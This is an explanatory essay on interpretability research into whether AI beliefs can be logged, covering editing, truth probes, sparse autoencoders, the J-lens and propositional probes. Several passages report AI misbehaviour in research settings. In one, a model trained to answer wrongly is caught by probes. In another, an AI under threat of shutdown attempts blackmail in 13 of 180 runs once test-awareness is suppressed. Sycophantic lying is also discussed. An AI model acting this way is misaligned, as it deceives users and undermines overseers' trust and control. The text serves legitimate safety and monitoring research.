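The edit had effects well beyond the sentence that defined it. When asked how to get from Berlin to the Eiffel Tower, an edited GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, recommended a train to Rome. Across 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, the model gave the new object a higher probability than the original in nearly every case with the original wording and in 96.4 percent of cases with a paraphrase. For facts about related subjects that should not have changed, such as the Louvre's location in Paris, it gave the true answer the higher probability 75.4 percent of the time, compared with 78.1 percent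 before editing.

The effect of such an edit turned out to be narrow, though it looks a lot like a change of belief. Meng and colleagues note that an edit works in only one direction, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. J. Thibodeau examined such limits in a 2022 post, *But is it really in Rome?*. The edited model placed the tower in Rome only if the prompt contained the words "Eiffel Tower". Without them it behaved as if unedited, and it still placed the tower in Paris when the prompt was about Paris. Thibodeau also edited a model to say that cheese comes from cow dung. This had no effect on "fromage", though it shifted the probabilities for some related words, such as "cheddar". *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tests edited models with negated questions. If an edit makes "English" the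 answer to a question, the model should not also answer "English" when the question is negated, but edited models tended to do so. The paper concludes that much of the apparent success of editing comes from shortcuts.

A successful edit is also weak evidence about where the model stored the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) points out that the edit alone does not show that the chosen place to edit was necessary or the best one. Changing a different layer might have worked just as well.

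These failures are a strong reason not to log "believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" for the edited model, but a weaker reason not to log "believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" for the original. The original model may have stored several consistent associations, such as one from the tower to Paris and another from Paris to the tower, and the edit may have changed only one of them. If so, the tracing found part of what sustains the belief.

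### Training a probe

A probe starts from sentences whose truth the researcher already knows. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, give the examples "China is bigger than the Vatican", which is true, and "Russia is smaller than Hungary", which is false. The researcher runs the model on many such sentences and saves an activation *h* for each. The probe never receives the sentences, only the activations and the labels. A linear probe turns an activation into a probability by taking a weighted sum and squeezing it into the range from 0 to 1:

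$$p = \sigma(w\cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* to minimize the average loss over *N* labeled examples, where *y* is 1 for a true sentence and 0 for a false one:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i\log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]$$

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the sentence about China produces (1.5, 0.5) while the sentence about Russia produces (−0.5, 1). With *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = 0, the weighted sums are 2.5 and −2, and the probabilities are 0.92 and 0.12. The average loss is about 0.10. A worse choice, *w* = (0, 1), gives probabilities of 0.62 and 0.73 and a loss of about 0.89, so training would move away from it. The final *w* is a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far an activation lies along it.

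The 0.92 describes how well the probe can classify this activation. It is not the model's credence, because a probe might classify a sentence easily even if the model's credence in the proposition is only slightly above 0.5.

### The Othello board

A board game suits this method because the researcher always knows the true state of the board. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip the opponent's discs that they enclose. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, usually called Othello-GPT, to predict legal next moves. The training data contained only lists of moves, without the rules or any description of the board.

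Li and colleagues then trained probes to recover the state of each square from the activations. For example, a probe could distinguish positions with a black disc on e4 from positions without one. Since this correlation alone would not show that the model used the information, they also changed the activations. As Chalmers describes it, they turned an activation that the probe read as a black disc on e4 into one that it read as a white disc, and the model then made moves that suited a white disc there. Together, the two results are much better evidence for an entry about e4 than either would be alone, because one concerns whether the model has the information and the other whether it uses it.

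Their successful probes were nonlinear, and a flexible enough probe might compute the color of a disc from other facts in the activations even if the model never did. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that a linear probe was enough if it tested whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine" or "yours") instead of whether it was black or white.

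If a model's activations contain whether the disc on e4 belongs to the player about to move, and which player that is, a linear probe can read "mine" directly and still fail on "black". Let *m* be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when *m* and *t* are equal, at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white when they differ, at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the black points from the white ones, because both pairs have the same midpoint, (0, 0).

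A researcher who tried only linear probes for color might have concluded that the model had no usable record of the board. Friedman and Duede take this as a warning that probes can impose the researcher's own concepts. The choice of concepts also affects how a log entry is worded. "There is a black disc on e4" and "there is a disc of mine on e4" could both be true of the same position, but the second seems closer to how the model tracks the board. The model predicts moves for both players, so "mine" changes sides every turn and doesn't refer to a lasting self the way it does when a person says it.

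The original result does not seem to depend on one small network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard tested several language models on Othello with new probing methods, and Friedman and Duede report that some of the crucial results held for these models too.

### The search for a direction of truth

Each Othello probe tests one thing about one square. Several researchers have looked for a more general test, using a single direction along which a model separates the statements it takes to be true from those it takes to be false. With such a direction, one could check how the model classifies almost any proposition.

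Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell claimed early success in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). They trained a small three-layer network to tell simple true statements from false ones using a model's activations. The statements covered six topics, including cities and animals. Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes of this kind failed on negated statements. A probe that handles "Paris is in France" but not "Paris is not in France" may have learned which words usually go together.

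Collin Burns and colleagues had already built negation into the training objective in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their probe needs no labels. For each statement and its negation it gives two probabilities, *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, and training minimizes the average of

$$\big(p^{+}-(1-p^{-})\big)^2+\min(p^{+},p^{-})^2$$

The first term penalizes pairs that don't sum to 1. The second penalizes readings near 0.5, since otherwise the probe could output 0.5 for everything. Readings of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The method is appealing because such a probe might work on questions that nobody can answer. But other properties also reverse under negation. Whether a typical newspaper would print a statement reverses nearly as reliably as its truth, so a probe that tracked this property would have almost as low a loss. The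 objective also doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true".

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark went back to labeled statements in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). According to Friedman and Duede, they argued that large enough models have a clear linear structure for truth, which carries over between datasets, and that interventions can make a model treat a statement as true or as false. In *Truth Is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explained the trouble with negation by using two directions instead of one. Their picture is approximately

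$$h \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau s\, t_P$$

where *μ* is an average activation, *τ* is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and *s* is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The direction *t*<sub>G</sub> tracks truth in general, and *t*<sub>P</sub> tracks it with a sign that flips under negation. Suppose that the two are perpendicular. A probe trained only on affirmative statements will tend to learn their sum. On a negated statement, its reading is then *τ*(|*t*<sub>G</sub>|² − |*t*<sub>P</sub>|²), apart from a constant. If both directions are equally long, the reading says nothing about truth, and if *t*<sub>P</sub> is longer, the probe gets negated statements backwards. Training on both kinds of statement lets the probe find *t*<sub>G</sub>.

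Two studies from 2025 support the view that probes fail on negation mostly because of weak models and narrow training data. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, found that probes on Llama-2-7B, a small older model, did not carry over to negated statements on any of the six topics. On the more capable Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, all the simple probes succeeded on all six. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, found that probes trained directly on negated statements performed as well as probes for the original statements.

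### Changes of subject and situation

A probe that handles negation can still fail to generalize across tasks. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained separate probes for different tasks and found that the probes transferred poorly and had nearly perpendicular directions. They argue against any universal direction of truth.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, think that general and specialized directions coexist. They tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical statements. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of statement they were trained on and generalized well to the other four.

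Probes for ordinary truth did much worse on what Ying and colleagues call sycophantic lying, scoring only about 0.55. The model first answered a science or mathematics question without any context, then got the same question from a user who claimed relevant expertise and favored a particular answer. The researchers labeled the reply a lie if the model switched to the user's answer. But a single probe trained on all the kinds of data together performed well on all of them, so a general direction did exist, and training on narrower data had not found it.

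Perpendicular directions are also weaker evidence than they seem. Activations vary a lot along some dimensions and hardly at all along others, and what a probe does along the quiet ones makes little difference. Ying and colleagues therefore compared directions by weighting them with the covariance Σ of the test data:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\, w_B}}$$

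In a hypothetical example, the probes (1, 10) and (1, −10) have an ordinary cosine similarity of −0.98, so they seem almost opposite. But if the variance is 100 along the first dimension and 0.01 along the second, their weighted similarity is +0.98, and they will rank most statements similarly. In the actual experiments, the weighted measure accounted for 98 percent of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary one.

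Calling the changed answer in the sycophancy test a lie assumes that the model still believes its original one. But the model might have changed its mind, since a claim by someone with a doctorate in mathematics is some evidence about a mathematics question. A probe that classified the new answer as true would then be right about the model's current belief, even though the test would count this as an error. The joint probe's success shows that the activations distinguish these cases from ordinary agreement, but not that the model still believes its first answer.

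The general direction also did poorly when tested for whether the model uses it. Ying and colleagues added various truth directions to the computation of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured the odds of the correct answer against a wrong one on 1,024 factual questions. Specialized directions raised the odds by about 5 percent on average, while the general direction lowered them by about 7 percent. These effects are small, and a test with only factual questions may favor the specialized directions. Still, a state that researchers can read across every subject but that the model barely relies on is a poor candidate for belief by the standards of Harding or of Herrmann and Levinstein, though it could be useful for monitoring.

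Instructions to deceive create a similar difficulty. If the training data always calls for correct answers, then "true" and "the answer the model is supposed to give" have the same labels, and a probe could learn either. When the task calls for wrong answers, the two have opposite labels. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) calls this problem perfect aliasing. It also cites other work from 2026, according to which a change of context rotates and rescales the truth direction without destroying it. If so, a probe trained in one context can fail in another even though the information is still there, and training on a mixture of contexts should help.

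### Whether unstable answers mean no belief

Chalmers responds to critics, who often say that language models are too unreliable to believe anything, by pointing out that people also get many things wrong. If a model consistently gives the same answer, right or wrong, that suggests a true or false belief. He compares answers that change with the prompt to half-belief, drawing on the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who calls the condition "in-between believing". For example, a man whose office has moved from the third floor to the fifth tells visitors the right floor, but most mornings he still presses 3 in the elevator. Neither "he believes that his office is on the fifth floor" nor "he doesn't believe it" describes him well, though he might be said to have one belief in conversation and another in the elevator.

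The edited GPT models fit this description. A log could accurately record that such a model takes the Eiffel Tower to be in Rome when a prompt names the tower, and in Paris when a prompt is about Paris. But the more circumstances an entry has to list, the less it explains, and an entry that listed every wording separately would only be a record of outputs. Averaging across wordings would not solve the problem. A model that outputs "yes" for 14 out of 20 wordings of a question does not therefore have a credence of 0.7, any more than the man in the elevator is 70 percent confident about his floor.

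Haller and colleagues argue that the instability is in the model's internal representations, not only in its answers. They altered true and false statements with typos, stray punctuation, unusual word order, and translation into French and Spanish. They then trained and tested new probes on the altered versions, so their results don't depend on whether a probe trained on the original statements still works on altered ones. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, probes scored at least 0.96 on simple original statements, and the scores fell as the text became less like ordinary writing. They fell just as steeply on questions that the model could answer correctly. Larger models were not clearly better, and the largest one tested, with 70 billion parameters, did worst with the nonlinear probe.

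They conclude that the models' knowledge is shallow. Another possible explanation is that the models failed to understand some of the altered sentences. A person who can't understand a badly garbled sentence about Paris still has the same beliefs about Paris. This explanation fits the translation results less well, because translation lowered the scores without making the text noticeably less predictable to the model, though errors by the translation program may have contributed.

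Even perfectly stable readings would not show that a probe detects belief. Friedman and Duede point out that it may be detecting acceptance, Bratman's term for treating something as settled for practical purposes, whether or not one believes it. A lawyer preparing a defense may accept that the client is innocent while believing otherwise. Acceptance varies with what is at stake, while belief is supposed to respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts. Telling them apart therefore requires changing the stakes and the evidence separately and observing what the system does, but ordinary probe datasets vary neither.

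### The need for known answers

All the supervised methods need propositions whose truth value the researcher knows. Othello provides them at every move, as do small artificial worlds in which a program can check whether the key is in the chest. Labels are much harder to get for the questions an AI system deals with in real work, which Chalmers regards as a general problem for probing. The labels also record what is true, not what the model believes, so training works only if the two mostly agree. The labels are wrong or missing where a model is systematically mistaken or knows something that people don't, and a log would be especially valuable in these cases. Researchers can partly get around this by training a false belief into a model, but they then know the answer only for the belief they implanted.

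Causal tracing and probing also require someone to think of the proposition first. Tracing handles one fact at a time and needs many runs of the model for each. Standard probes need separate training for each proposition. A general truth probe would not, but someone would still have to write the sentence to test. In Othello, a researcher can test every proposition about the state of a square, because 64 squares with three possible states each give 192 propositions. Nobody can write such a list for a coding agent in the middle of a task, so its log would omit any belief that nobody thought to test for.

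## From active concepts to whole propositions

A truth probe can only test sentences that somebody has already written down. Other methods start from the activations and list the active concepts, so nobody has to guess in advance what might matter. But a list of concepts doesn't show who did what to whom. On one standard view, which Chalmers describes, a proposition is a structure built out of concepts, and "Greg hired Laura" and "Laura hired Greg" are different structures built from the same three. Similarly, if a passage gives each of two people a country, an occupation and a favorite food, a thought log has to record the right pairings. Someone who has only the list of names, countries, occupations and foods can pair them up in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways. With ten people and ten countries, there are over 3.6 million possible pairings.

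### Sparse autoencoders and feature logs

A single number in an activation rarely corresponds to anything recognizable. The usual explanation is that a network represents many more features than its activations have numbers, so each feature corresponds to a direction, and these directions overlap. The overlap causes little interference as long as few features are active at once.

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the overlap. Given an activation *h*, it computes a strength *f*<sub>i</sub> for each feature and then rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' directions *d*<sub>i</sub>:

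$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=b_d+\sum_i f_i d_i$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrix *W*<sub>e</sub>, the constants and the directions to minimize, on average over a large body of text,

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

with every direction held to length 1. The first term penalizes a poor copy of the activation and the second penalizes long lists, so a larger *λ* gives fewer active features and a worse copy. Nobody tells the autoencoder which concepts to look for. People, or another language model, name each feature afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

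Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) applied the method to a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, of which on the order of a hundred were active at once. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English and other languages, and to photographs of it. When the researchers held this feature at a high value, the model described itself as the bridge.

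A feature log would record which features were active at each token, and how strongly. For the sentence "Greg did not move to Italy", it might list features for a male first name, negation, moving house and Italy. A reader would probably guess the proposition from these, but the same features could be active for "Greg, who was not rich, moved to Italy". The reader could check the sentence to find out which was meant, but would then be interpreting the text instead of the model. This check is also impossible when the model represents something that nobody has written.

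Some features may not represent concepts. Anthropic's study also found a feature for sycophantic praise, which was active on flattering text and made the model flatter the user when the researchers amplified it. The feature seems to represent the concept of sycophancy if it is active while the model reads a complaint about a flatterer, but it is more like a trait if it is active because the model is about to flatter someone. A person can likewise be a flatterer without thinking about flattery. The entry "sycophancy, 6.3" fits both cases, and it doesn't mean that the model wants to please anyone in either case.

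By 2026 researchers were using sparse autoencoders alongside several newer tools. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) used them for a rough first sorting of a model's representations, and warned that the features may not divide those representations in the right places. Many of the million features in their dictionary tracked clerical details, such as the loop variable in a countdown or the first digit of a page range in a citation, and a full feature log would contain a great many of these. Such dictionaries also take a lot of compute to train, but other methods depend on them, including attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another on a single prompt.

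### The Jacobian lens

The main tool in the work of Gurnee and colleagues, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, needs no dictionary and gives its readings in words. It estimates which words an activation disposes the model to produce, either immediately or later in the text. Suppose one number in the residual stream at layer *ℓ* changed slightly. Each number in the final layer, *L*, would then change by some amount, and the table of these rates of change is called a Jacobian matrix. It varies from prompt to prompt, so the researchers averaged it over 1,000 prompts, over every position *t*, and over every position *t′* from *t* onward:

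$$J_\ell=\underset{\text{prompts},\;t,\;t'\ge t}{\text{mean}}\;\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

Multiplying an activation by this matrix estimates what the activation typically contributes to the final layer. The model's own output step then turns the result into scores for words:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here "norm" rescales the vector, *W*<sub>U</sub> gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. As a toy example, let activations have only two numbers and leave out the rescaling:

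$$J_\ell h_\ell=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-0.5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\\0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

If the first number is the score for "spider" and the second the score for "ant", the readout is 0.82 for "spider" and 0.18 for "ant".

The lens differs from a prediction of the next word because it averages across contexts. When a prompt asks how many legs a spider has, the model's spider state pushes it toward "8", but in most other contexts it doesn't, so the average keeps the general tendency to say "spider". An older method, the logit lens, leaves out *J*<sub>ℓ</sub> and applies the output step directly to the activation. It works nearly as well in late layers, but in earlier ones it often returns meaningless fragments.

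The lens assigns each token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer, which Gurnee and colleagues call a J-lens vector. There are more tokens than dimensions, so combining enough of these vectors could produce any activation, and the researchers therefore allow only a few at a time. The J-space is the set of weighted sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. An activation's J-space component is the nearest point in that set. In the models they studied, J-space components explained at most 10 percent of the variation in activations. The researchers compare the J-space to the "global workspace" of a theory in neuroscience, a limited-capacity store whose contents are available to many brain processes at once.

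### Swapping and removing words

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered "Soccer". When the researchers replaced only the activation's Soccer component with an equally large Rugby component, the model answered "Rugby".

Swaps can also change a step that the model never puts into words. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, and swapping it for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such two-step questions, swapping the unspoken step produced the answer that matched the new concept 54 percent of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

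These swaps don't show that the J-space matters more than other directions carrying the same concept. So Gurnee and colleagues built a representation of each concept without the lens, split it into its J-space component and the remainder, and swapped each part separately.

| What they swapped | New item among the model's top five reports | Answer to a two-step question changed to match |
|---|---|---|
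| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of the concept | 5% | 28% |

The J-space component accounted for only 6 or 7 percent of the variation in the report experiment, and typically 10 to 15 percent in the other, but it produced most of the effect. Swapping the remainder while holding the relevant J-space contents fixed changed only 6 percent of the two-step answers.

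If a J-lens vector carries a concept in a general form, the same swap should work for different questions. Swapping France for China changed the capital, language and continent that the model gave. Across 16 kinds of question, however, swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. At normal strength, they worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of 48 with number words. The model may do arithmetic on small numbers outside the J-space, or represent those numbers in a form that the lens misses.

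The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position, except those for words the model was about to output. When they did this across the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Performance hardly changed on multiple-choice tests, sentiment classification and finding an answer in a passage. On math problems, performance fell much less if the model wrote out its reasoning, presumably because it could keep the intermediate results in its written text.

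Other results are a problem for using the lens as a log, because by the use condition the log would include some states the model isn't using for its task and omit some that it is. In one experiment, the model read a Spanish passage, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while it read the question that followed. When asked for the language, it answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the readouts about equally often in all these tasks, so its appearance doesn't show that the model is using it for the task at hand. The readouts can also omit information the model is using. A model continuing a passage with lines of fixed width breaks its lines in roughly the right places, which requires keeping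 track of their length, yet no number appears in the readout unless the task calls for the count explicitly.

### Single words without syntax or attitude

The J-lens produces a ranked list of single tokens. "Prompt injection", the name for an attack that hides instructions in a document, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and a reader has to notice that they belong together. Gurnee and colleagues offer a partial remedy called the template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, they average the activations at points where the word is about to come next, and subtract what such points have in common. This recovers "blackmail" where the J-lens gives only "black", and swapping Tchaikovsky for Beethoven in the activations changes the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German. The list of words is fixed in advance, though. They also describe a variant that produces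 short phrases, which belongs with methods for turning activations into sentences.

Longer words don't solve the problem of structure. The paper concedes that a readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three fit together, and says it is plausible that the model arranges its concepts in a way the lens can't detect.

A log of active concepts also omits attitudes. In another experiment, the model copied an unrelated sentence under an instruction either to think about the Golden Gate Bridge or not to. Across 40 such concepts, the concept appeared near the top of the readout in nearly every trial under either instruction, so a log would have recorded the bridge both times. The accompanying words differed, however. Words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93 percent of the trials with the negative instruction and "damn" in 82 percent, and neither ever appeared with the positive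 one. These words may express annoyance at having failed, but the researchers note that they haven't shown that the failure causes them, and the instruction alone might.

The same doubt applies to Gurnee and colleagues' most striking example. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a test scenario in which an AI assistant with access to a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut the assistant down. Before the model had written anything, the readouts included "leverage", "threatening", "murder" and "solution". Gurnee and colleagues interpret these words as a sign that the model was considering coercion. But the model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, and the readouts from early in the prompt also included "fake" and "fictional". The same words would plausibly appear if the model had recognized that the scenario was designed to tempt it into blackmail.

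Removing the words associated with being tested led to blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, so the model had some tendency to blackmail that recognizing the test was suppressing. This is important for understanding what the model might do, but it doesn't show whether "leverage" belonged to a plan, a suspicion or a summary of the emails in the original runs. The researchers also report that some readouts make no sense to them. They haven't measured how often this happens, so it is hard to judge how much evidence a few well-chosen words provide.

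### How models keep pairs together

Binding is the task of keeping track of which attribute belongs to which thing. When the pairs first appear in a prompt, the model can't have stored them in its weights, so the activations have to carry them. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models attach something like tags. Suppose a prompt reads "Greg lives in Italy. Carlos lives in France." On their account, the model gives Greg and Italy one tag and Carlos and France another. To answer a question about Greg, it retrieves the country with Greg's tag. The tags are vectors that the model adds to its representations of the words:

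$$Z_{\text{name}}=f_E(\text{name})+b_E(k),\qquad Z_{\text{country}}=f_A(\text{country})+b_A(k)$$

The *f* terms represent the words and the *b* terms are the tags, with *k* = 0 for the first pair and *k* = 1 for the second.

This account is easy to test. Subtracting the average activation for the first country from the average for the second gives an estimate of *b*<sub>A</sub>(1) − *b*<sub>A</sub>(0). Adding this difference to the activation for "Italy" and subtracting it from the activation for "France" swaps the countries' tags, so the model should place Greg in France. Swapping the names' tags as well should restore the original pairs.

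Feng and Steinhardt tried this on LLaMA 30B with prompts that gave each person a country and asked for the city. Without changes, the model was right at least 99 percent of the time. Its accuracy fell to 3 percent or less when they exchanged the tags of only the countries or only the names, and returned to at least 97 percent when they exchanged both. Adding random vectors instead had almost no effect. They found the same mechanism in every sufficiently large model of the two families they examined, although one question-answering task relied on a different mechanism.

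### Propositional probes

If tags show which words belong together, a program can read whole propositions. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built one for Tulu-2-13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2. Their passages describe two people, giving each a country, an occupation and a favorite food, which makes six propositions per passage. Applied to the countries of Greg and Carlos, the method goes as follows:

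1. A name probe examines the activation at every token. It has a vector for each name on a fixed list, and picks the name whose vector gives the highest dot product with the activation, or nothing if all the products are below a threshold. It finds "Greg" and "Carlos".
2. A country probe does the same with a list of countries and finds "Italy" and "France".
3. A binding test measures how strongly each country goes with each name, and the program chooses the stronger match.
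4. The program fills in the relation from the type of word. Countries always go with LivesIn.

The binding test compares two activations *Z*<sub>s</sub> and *Z*<sub>t</sub> by

$$d(Z_s,Z_t)=Z_s^{\top}U S^2 U^{\top}Z_t$$

where *U* picks out 50 directions, from a space of 5,120 dimensions, that carry the tags, and *S* weights them by importance. To find the directions, the researchers measured how small changes to a name's activation and to an attribute's activation jointly affect whether the model pairs them. As an invented example, suppose there are only two such directions, with weights of 4 and 1. Greg's activation has the values (3, 1) along them, Carlos's (−2, 1), Italy's (2, 1) and France's (−3, 0). The score for Greg and Italy is then 4 × 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 × 1 = 25. All four scores are:

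| | Greg | Carlos |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 25 | −15 |
| France | −36 | 24 |

The output is LivesIn(Greg, Italy) and LivesIn(Carlos, France). Building propositions from parts avoids the need to train a probe for each one. If each of the four lists had 50 entries, 200 vectors would cover 50 × 150 = 7,500 possible propositions.

The researchers trained the probes only on simple template sentences, then tested them on the same kind of sentences, on short stories that GPT-3.5 had written from those sentences, and on Spanish translations of the stories. They compared the probes with simply asking the model about each person. In the table, "exact" is the share of passages for which the answer contained all six correct propositions and no others. "Overlap" is the number of propositions in both the answer and the truth, divided by the number in either.

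| Test | Asking: exact | Asking: overlap | Probes: exact | Probes: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Short stories | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.78 |
| Template sentences, with "Always answer the opposite" | 0.07 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Short stories, with the same instruction | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
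| Spanish stories, with the same instruction | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Spanish stories, model trained to answer wrongly in Spanish | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.68 |

A control experiment shows how much a list of concepts leaves out. On template sentences, the separate probes for names, countries, occupations and foods each found the right words at least 99 percent of the time. But when the researchers replaced the 50 binding directions with random ones, the program never got a whole passage right, and the overlap between its answers and the truth fell to 0.33. An answer with three of six propositions right gets that score, because the answer and the truth contain nine distinct propositions between them and share three. Assigning everything to Greg would give the same score.

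When instructed to answer the opposite, the model rarely got a whole passage right, though an overlap of about 0.5 corresponds to four correct propositions out of six. The probes scored almost the same as without the instruction. Training the model to answer wrongly in Spanish reduced its own scores to zero and also lowered the probes' scores. After this training, a monitor that relied on the model's answers would have got none of the facts in the Spanish stories right, whereas the probes still recovered most of them.

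This does not show that the model is lying. The probes recover the content of the passage as the model has understood it, and a model can understand that a story places Greg in Italy without believing that Greg exists. The instruction to answer the opposite also gives the model an ordinary reason to answer wrongly, and nobody would expect that instruction to make it forget the passage. Training the model to answer wrongly is a better test, because nothing in the prompt then explains the wrong answers.

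The probes sometimes reproduce the model's errors too. Feng and colleagues also gave the model passages that stated the genders of people in stereotypically male or female occupations. Both the model's answers and the binding test were less accurate when a passage went against the stereotype, though the binding test was affected much less. Some of the bias therefore seems to enter when the model pairs the words, so even a probe that read the pairs perfectly would record the mistake.

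### Negation, relations and change

The lookup procedure assigns every country it finds to some name. If a passage mentions only Greg, then "Greg has never lived in Italy" and "Greg dreams of moving to Italy" would both produce LivesIn(Greg, Italy), if the name and country probes responded as usual. The researchers generated their test passages from positive propositions, so this weakness doesn't affect the scores above. It would matter a great deal in a log, because most of the interesting entries about a system's goals describe things that aren't yet true.

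The binding score also can't show the direction of a relation. Swapping the two activations doesn't change the score, so a high score for "Greg hired Laura" would show that Greg and Laura belong together but not who hired whom. Feng and colleagues list the roles that words play in a relation, and changes of state, as topics for further research.

An earlier probe, from *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), could handle relations in a different way. A language model encoded sentences such as "the key is in the chest", and the probe compared these encodings with the activations. Word order fixes the direction of the relation. But, as with a truth probe, someone has to supply every candidate sentence.

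Facts that change are harder to read from a model's activations. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) examined passages in which objects move in and out of seven boxes. Probes showed that Llama-3.1-70B does not consistently encode the contents of all the boxes in the activations at the final token. A logger that read only those activations would therefore miss much of what the model can work out from the passage. It would have to collect information from earlier positions and apply the changes itself, so the log might record the logger's reasoning instead of the model's.

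Longer passages cause trouble for binding too. In a passage about three people, Feng and colleagues' similarity score didn't clearly separate the second person from the third. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) suggests one reason why adding people would make this worse. It found, across nine models and ten tasks, that retrieving an item by its position works well for the first and last items but becomes unreliable in the middle. Models compensate with two other mechanisms, one that uses the content of the paired word and one that points directly to the item. A reader designed around a single kind of tag would probably miss pairs that the model can still retrieve.

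The J-lens covers every token in the vocabulary, so it could replace the closed word lists by finding the concepts for the binding test to pair. But the binding test compares activations at different tokens, such as "Greg" and "Italy", while the lens often finds several unspoken concepts in a single activation. When "spider", "legs" and "eight" are all active at the same position, the test has no separate activations to compare.

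## Recording goals, intentions and degrees of belief

Researchers can train a probe for truth because they can label the training sentences as true or false without looking inside the model. They have no such labels for goals, because whether a model wants to win a game, for example, depends on the internal states the probe is supposed to find. Chalmers notes that probing suits belief-like attitudes but does not obviously extend to goals or probabilities without independent information about them.

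A model's training objective doesn't reliably reveal its goals, because the model can learn a different goal that earns the same reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to agents.

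### Two unknowns in one choice

Actions are the obvious alternative source of evidence, but they depend on what an agent believes as well as on what it wants. Suppose an agent has credence *p* that it will rain. Having an umbrella in the rain brings a gain of *G*, and carrying one on a dry day has a cost of *C*. The agent takes the umbrella if

$$p\,G > (1-p)\,C$$

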